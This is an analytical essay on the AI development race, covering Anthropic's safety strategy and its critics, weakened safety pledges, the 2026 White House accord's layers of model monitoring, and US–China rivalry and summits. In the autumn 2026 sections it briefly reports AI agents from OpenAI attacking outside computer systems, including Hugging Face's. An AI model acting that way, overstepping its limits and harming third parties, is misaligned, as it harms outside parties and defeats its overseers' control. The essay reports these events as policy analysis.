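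Amodei's most concrete example is recruitment. He says that when candidates join because of a responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he says, other companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice. This resembles Ralph Winter's argument about company law, except that recruits, rather than shareholders, can see and penalise low standards. It should work best for practices that outsiders can observe. A recruit can find out whether a company publishes its safety research, but not easily whether it shortened a test. Amodei does not name the practices or the companies, and a rival could become interested in a practice without adopting it.

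He concedes that although a leading company can do more to improve other companies' safety practices, being ahead "also accelerates the field". Anthropic's overall effect on risk therefore depends on whether its influence on safety outweighs the speed it adds. Amodei thinks the company's record vindicates the strategy, but nobody has measured either effect, and Gan's model suggests that one careful lab would slow its rivals only a little.

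In September 2026 Amodei applied the strategy to outside scrutiny. Anthropic committed to "embedded evaluators", staff from independent groups such as METR who have employee-like access and check whether the company keeps its safety promises. Amodei asked governments to require the same of other frontier developers, and compared the evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks.

Dave Karpf, a critic of technology companies, replied that banks have supervisors because the government requires them. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) asks who would pay the evaluators. Karpf argues that if the AI companies do, the evaluators will depend on the people they are checking, and that if they earn far less than the engineers at the next desk, they will eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic. He compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before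 the energy company collapsed in scandal. Karpf believes that Amodei is sincere but that his proposals all benefit Anthropic, which already does much of what it wants the law to demand of others.

Karpf is right that a company can withdraw access it has granted voluntarily. But Amodei asked for a legal requirement, and a rule can be good even if it suits the company proposing it. Karpf's better point is that the industry should not write the details of the rule, since those determine who pays the evaluators and what happens when they find a problem.

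*The MisAnthropic Statement*, released on 18 November 2026 ahead of Anthropic's stock market listing, is a harsher attack. It accuses Anthropic of warning about recursively self-improving AI (AI that builds its own more capable successors) while racing to build it first. It says that the company has "quietly weakened its safety pledges" and lobbied for self-serving regulation, and concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". In *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research organisation, announced that it had joined the signatories.

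About 430 people had signed by the following evening, according to *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart* (Frank, 2026). They include Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, and Guillaume Verdon, who became a leading voice for accelerating AI under the name "Beff Jezos". People with such different aims can agree that Anthropic doesn't deserve its reputation without agreeing on what it should do instead. The statement is too short to contain evidence, so the accusation about weakened pledges has to be judged on the company's record.

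### Safety policies under pressure

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The company set out which safeguards it would need before its models reached certain levels of dangerous capability, and promised a pause if the safeguards were not ready. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. At a summit in Seoul the same month, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks, and Meta, Microsoft and Amazon were among those that did so in early 2025.

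This is the best evidence for a race to the top, since rivals adopted something Anthropic had done first. But governments deserve some credit. Britain had asked leading companies to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023, and companies made the Seoul promises to governments rather than to customers or recruits.

Several frameworks also allow for a race to the bottom. In the October 2024 version of its framework, Anthropic said that it might lower the safeguards it required for a dangerous capability if a rival was about to reach that capability without equivalent ones. In April 2025, OpenAI said that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but that it would first confirm that the risks had changed and would announce the adjustment. Google DeepMind said that whether it used its own protocols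 might depend on whether others in the field adopted them.

Anthropic reasoned that it would add little to a danger that a rival had already created. This is often true of misuse, because a criminal who can already use an unguarded model gains little from a second one. The reasoning is less convincing for accidents. If two systems each had an independent 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one did so would be 19 per cent, so the second would add almost as much risk as the first.

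There is also some evidence of less careful testing. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups only days to test its latest models, down from months previously. People familiar with the matter blamed competition. OpenAI said that automation had made its tests more efficient, which could explain some of the reduction. But one person who had tested GPT-4 said that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months. According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), the New York Times later reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

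In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause the training or delay the release of new models whenever safety measures lagged behind capabilities. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said that stopping alone "wouldn't actually help anyone" if rivals continued. According to Time, Anthropic kept a narrower promise to delay development if it believed that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

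*The MisAnthropic Statement* is therefore right that Anthropic weakened a pledge, although "quietly" is a poor description of a change that Kaplan defended in public. In explaining the change, he came close to admitting that the race to the top had not gone far enough. Other companies had copied Anthropic in publishing a framework, which is visible and fairly easy to do, but Anthropic did not expect them to join it in stopping.

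Anthropic kept some unilateral restraint. In April 2026 it withheld Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model, from general release because the model was so good at finding ways to attack computer systems. It gave selected partners access first so that they could strengthen their defences, as *The Deferral Trap* describes. Holding back a finished model costs revenue, but the company can keep developing the next one.

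### The slowdown calls of autumn 2026

Many people inside the companies wanted a slower pace before their chief executives endorsed one. By 28 July 2026, 1,134 people had signed the public statement *Pacing the Frontier*, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI and 191 from Google, according to a copy of the list (akrolsmir, 2026). In his first essay, published that September, Amodei argued for slowing down because AI was playing a growing role in building its successors and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside computer systems that summer, including those of the AI company Hugging Face.

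Within a day, leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed with him, but this did not oblige anyone to slow down. Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, thinks the companies see themselves in a prisoner's dilemma, which has the same structure as the original payoff table. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, he adds that Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations above a trillion dollars, and that AI stocks fell after the calls for restraint. However, Altman said safety concerns would delay OpenAI's listing.

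Anthropic itself committed to admitting evaluators and has begun working with them, but it did not promise to slow down on its own. Under Amodei's plan, a slowdown would come from common limits among companies in democratic countries and from an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian states. Some of the common limits would be legally difficult without government support. Amodei still opposes a complete halt, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first.

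On 29 September President Trump and executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use
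- an internal team that checks those controls
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board of directors that oversees the rest

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no new legal requirements and does not limit how fast anyone may develop AI. In Gan's model, stricter audits of this kind lower the risk without changing the speed of the race. Amodei called the accord "a start". David Sacks, a Trump adviser on AI, presented it as the companies "accepting responsibility" for safety.

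In November Amodei outlined a law that would go further. It would require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators. It would also limit the speed of AI development, to prevent full recursive self-improvement and to pace progress at the frontier. Anthropic says it has taken first steps towards following these principles voluntarily and hopes to formalise them, but its rivals have no duty to do the same until a legislature acts.

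## The US–China race and the critics of race talk

American companies and officials who say they cannot stop developing AI usually point to China or, like Amodei, to authoritarian states in general. Critics answer that China is not running the race Americans describe, and that talking about such a race may help cause one.

### From a Chinese plan to a race for AGI

Transformer dates American fears of losing an AI race to 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. Vladimir Putin said that year that whoever led in AI would "become the ruler of the world". *From Technical Goal to Geopolitical Weapon*, by the blogger sosanzma, treats his remark as the start of the race. In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress had created and Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt chaired, warned that the United States was unprepared.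 It recommended a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment. Responsible Statecraft quotes its complaint that the government "still operates at human speed, not machine speed". This was a race to stay ahead in many uses of AI, with no defined end point.

After ChatGPT's release, the idea spread in Washington that the race had a finish line. On this view, AGI was close and would arrive suddenly, and the first country to build it would gain lasting dominance. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this case in June 2024 in a widely read essay series, "Situational Awareness", which called for a trillion-dollar expansion of computing and energy capacity to beat China. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, went further that year and called for "a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire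 AGI (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*).

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which matched leading American models with far fewer resources, according to the AI Now Institute's *AI's False Gods* (2025). Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI the same day. David Sacks said R1 showed that Trump was right to do so, because the order had held back American companies "without asking whether China would do the same". That July the administration published its AI Action Plan, titled "Winning the Race". Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* (2025) reports that Trump said at an event that week, "America is the country that started the AI race," and promised that America would win it.

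### The case for racing

The argument for racing starts from the possibility of a decisive strategic advantage. Aschenbrenner expected superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, to give its owner overwhelming economic and military power. An intelligence explosion could turn a lead of a few months into such an advantage before anyone caught up. An American government that believes this must also consider whether China would join a pause. If China carried on, the pause would hand it the advantage, and a Chinese promise to stop would be hard to check.

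Aschenbrenner also argued that a lead makes AI safer, because a country with "a healthy lead" can "cash in" part of it for safety work. A country a year ahead, for example, could spend six months on safety and still finish first, while a country only a week ahead could not.

In his 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace", Amodei proposed a version of this that he called an "entente strategy" and credited to a draft from the think tank RAND. Allied democracies would build powerful AI quickly while restricting their rivals' access to advanced chips. They would then offer authoritarian countries a share of the economic benefits in return for becoming democracies, and those that refused would face a militarily superior alliance. According to *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025), Altman has also said that a more democratic world depends on democratic countries getting to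 AGI first.

Armstrong's model gives some support to the claim that a lead improves safety. When every team's capability is public, the leader takes more precautions the further it is ahead of the runner-up. But an American company's closest competitor is often another American company. If Anthropic is two weeks behind OpenAI, a national lead over China gives OpenAI no extra time for safety. The national lead helps only if American companies slow down together or the government merges their efforts into a single programme.

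Rendall and colleagues find other gaps in Aschenbrenner's plan. It requires the United States to reach superintelligence without provoking a Chinese attack, then either intimidate Beijing into accepting safety rules or overthrow its government without causing intolerable harm. The plan also depends on the winner wanting to use its lead to improve safety, and they doubt that the Trump administration would. They add that an American monopoly on superintelligence could help a dictator at home.

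James Fearon, a contributor to the Perry World House collection, disputes the premise of a decisive advantage. He thinks that even AGI would not let a state safely attack a well-prepared nuclear power. The attacker would have to find and destroy almost every weapon in an operation it could never rehearse, against a defender free to use decoys and other ways of delivering a bomb. If Fearon is right, coming second would be damaging but survivable, and accepting a serious risk of catastrophe to come first would make little sense. Karl Mueller, another contributor, points out that leaders act on what they believe, so a government that wrongly thought its nuclear deterrent was about to become useless might still strike first.

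In the same collection, Sarah Kreps makes a separate argument for speed that does not depend on anyone winning. She worries most about a long period before AGI in which states are unsure of each other's capabilities and may miscalculate. She argues that a faster and more transparent race would shorten that period. Transparency is doubtful, however, because a government that expects the winner to dominate the loser has a strong reason to hide what it is doing.

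### Selling chips or withholding them

Some people who want America to win the race are not thinking of AGI. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* distinguishes a military idea of victory from an economic one, in which AI is more like oil than nuclear weapons. Sacks holds the economic view that the United States wins if the world runs on American chips, software and models rather than Chinese ones. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, dismissed the idea of imminent AGI as a harmful distraction. The consultancy American Global Strategies (2026) argues that innovation and worldwide adoption will decide the competition, and that heavy-handed attempts to slow China are likely to backfire.

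These two ideas of winning lead to opposite advice on chips. If the race is to AGI, every advanced chip sold to China helps it get there. The Biden administration therefore restricted China's access to advanced chips in October 2022, and Anthropic has called for tighter controls. If the race is for adoption, each sale makes China more dependent on American technology and takes a customer from a Chinese chipmaker. So Sacks preferred Chinese AI systems to run on American chips, and Nvidia, which makes those chips, called the controls "misguided". The Trump administration later allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China under some conditions. Rendall and colleagues take this as a sign that the US was not consistently racing.

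According to Phenomenal World (2025), the chip controls of the Biden years may well have pushed Chinese companies to innovate, and this is no less likely than that they held those companies back. R1 showed that Chinese engineers could do a great deal with limited computing power, but it did not show how much more they would have done without the restrictions, so it cannot settle the question.

### Is China racing to AGI?

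Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI risk, and Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI policy, argue in The Wire China that American companies are racing each other to AGI. They say China's government mainly wants AI to raise productivity and move the economy away from low-cost exports.

China's published plans fit this reading. The AI+ Initiative, its most comprehensive AI strategy, concentrates on spreading AI through existing industries and does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, has only a cautious line about exploring "development paths for general artificial intelligence". The government had also made no concerted effort to bring the country's computing power under central control, according to Transformer, which considers this necessary for a serious state-led AGI project.

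Chinese companies are more ambitious. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said they are pursuing AGI, although with much less money than their American rivals. Transformer compares the roughly $2 billion Zhipu has raised with the $13 billion Microsoft alone has invested in OpenAI. That comparison probably overstates the gap, because it uses Zhipu, a start-up, rather than Alibaba, one of China's largest companies. But American companies are also spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres, whereas Chinese developers have tended to compete on efficiency, adoption and robotics.

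China's low spending does not make its aims clear. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, says that betting everything on computing power would make no sense for Chinese companies with fewer advanced chips and less capital. A supporter of export controls could reply that this shows the controls are working, and that China would race if it could. A secret programme would not appear in published plans either, although Rendall and colleagues see nothing like the secrecy that surrounded nuclear weapons.

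So the evidence supports the critics on a fairly narrow point, that up to mid-2026 China was competing for leadership in AI without a visible state programme to reach AGI first. It is a weaker guide to what Beijing would do if it came to think AGI was near. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke found that in 2025 most influential Chinese policy advisers did not think it was near, but this may be changing. In November 2026 Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Leaders who believe that have a strong reason to seek limits on AI, but also a reason, possibly a new one, to want to reach AGI first.

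### Race talk as a danger in itself

Before Roff and Scharre objected to the label "arms race", Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) distinguished the risks of talking about a race from the risks of running one. Its concerns were that competitors might cut corners on safety and governance, and that conflict might become more likely. Talk of a race can contribute to both even if no race exists. In the payoff table with two equilibria, a company that wrongly believes its rival is rushing will rush too. In Armstrong's model, talk that makes rivals more hostile raises enmity, so the leader takes fewer safety precautions even if its lead stays the same.

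The distinction is useful because better information can correct a false belief about a rival but will not stop a race in which both sides really gain by rushing. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh acknowledged that the rhetoric had some basis, noting that companies were competing for a small pool of researchers and that China had announced its ambition to lead. They also looked for ways to describe AI development that would encourage collaboration.

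Ó hÉigeartaigh's later essay "The most dangerous fiction" makes the stronger claim that the story of China racing the United States to superintelligence to secure lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He applies the word "fiction" specifically to this race, and he and Loke accept that rivalry between the two countries is unavoidable for now. He calls the story dangerous partly because it could become self-fulfilling.

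Companies have certainly found the story useful. The AI Now Institute's *US-China AI Race* (2023) and Transformer describe many cases, including these:

- In 2017, Altman sought billions of dollars for OpenAI from the US government, warning intelligence officials that China already had an "AGI Manhattan Project". One of them later concluded that this was a sales pitch.
- In 2018, a photographer captured Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a congressional hearing. They included the argument that breaking up Facebook "strengthens Chinese companies".
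- In 2021, a lobby group for Amazon, Apple, Google, Facebook and others argued that new competition laws would endanger national security. Twelve former defence officials signed a similar letter, and Politico found that all twelve had ties to organisations that big technology companies funded or were linked to.
- In 2024, a website financed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that SB 1047, a California bill requiring safety tests for powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI".
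- In 2025, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its advice on the AI Action Plan, and used the rivalry to argue for looser copyright rules on training data.

Politicians also use the argument. Senator Ted Cruz, quoted in Lawfare, said in May 2025 that America would win by innovating, not by imposing "European style regulations".

These cases show that companies invoke China when it suits them, but not that the companies disbelieve what they say or that it is false. Transformer's article also draws on a paper that its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh, so the article and Ó hÉigeartaigh are not independent sources. China's regulation of its own companies is better evidence against the lobbyists. While American firms were warning that competition and privacy laws would help an unrestrained rival, Beijing was taking action against Alibaba and Tencent and introducing data-protection rules.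 Those rules may be weakly enforced, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that China lets its technology companies do as they like.

### Is the race inevitable?

The AI Now Institute's larger complaint is that race talk presents a choice as inevitable. *AI's False Gods* argues that talk of AGI gives AI development a "veneer of inevitability" by suggesting that if one company does not build AGI, another will. Governments then have an excuse to do nothing. Amba Kak, the institute's co-executive director, predicted that officials would answer every concern about jobs, air, water or children with "But what about China?", in a remark quoted in *Trump's AI action plan to mix tech industry wishlist with culture war*. The institute also doubted that AGI was near. AI progress since 2025 has weakened that argument, but the point about inevitability does not depend on it.

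This directly challenges the claim that nobody can stop, and American policy gives the challenge some support. Officials who imposed chip controls believed that a government could slow AI development in another country by cutting off its supply of chips. They could presumably also slow companies at home, which depend on the same chips as well as on American electricity and building permits. The controls do not show that two rival governments could agree to hold back at the same time, which is harder.

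Hawks can answer that the rivalry exists whatever anyone calls it. China announced its goal of AI leadership in 2017, before most of the American speeches, and both countries would still care about military AI and control of the chip supply if people used gentler language. That seems right, and Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke largely agree. But the existence of a rivalry doesn't show that it has a finish line or that neither side would accept limits.

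Race talk is self-fulfilling if it causes countries to race. *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* (Werner, 2024) argues that framing AI as a contest between "us" and "them" gives China a reason to join a dangerous race, though it grants that the framing also wins government support for AI. Good evidence would be a Chinese decision to speed up that followed American rhetoric, along with records of officials giving that rhetoric as their reason. The evidence would also have to separate the effects of rhetoric from those of policy. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect" in which American technology controls lead China to look for leverage elsewhere, possibly over Taiwan. But Beijing might escalate in this way in response to the loss of chips even if no American had ever used the word "race".

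The closest thing to evidence about the effect of race language itself is an anecdote. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the AI Action Plan came out. A Chinese participant told the group that the plan's opening line, about a race for "global dominance", made things very difficult for people in China who wanted safety guardrails.

Critics warn that race talk could fulfil itself, but if they are right that China is still not racing to AGI, then years of American race talk have not yet produced a Chinese race. Race talk has come closer to fulfilling itself in the United States, where fear of China has helped to justify export controls, military spending and lighter regulation. The Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, as companies such as Scale AI and Palantir warned of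 falling behind. The request would probably have grown anyway as AI improved, so the share of the increase due to race talk is unknown.

### What Trump and Xi agreed in 2026

After a three-day summit in Washington that September, the two governments announced a channel for handling AI-related incidents and faster work on military crisis communications. The White House added that the leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, there were no major breakthroughs, but analysts thought the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating.

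Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control. But they agreed to establish "minimum guardrails", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports.

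Voice of America found no mention of the military agreement in any written statement released after the talks. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how the agreement would work. The incident channel has a firmer basis because both governments announced it, but it is for talking after something has gone wrong. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, rivals at intermediate levels of danger can sustain pacing only if each can quickly see that the other has sped up, which nothing announced in Washington or Shenzhen would allow.

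Chip controls continued alongside the talks. A new American rule covering data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies took effect on the day the leaders met in Shenzhen. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, advanced AI chips used in such data centres now require a licence. Chinese developers had been using data centres abroad to run Nvidia chips that they could not import.
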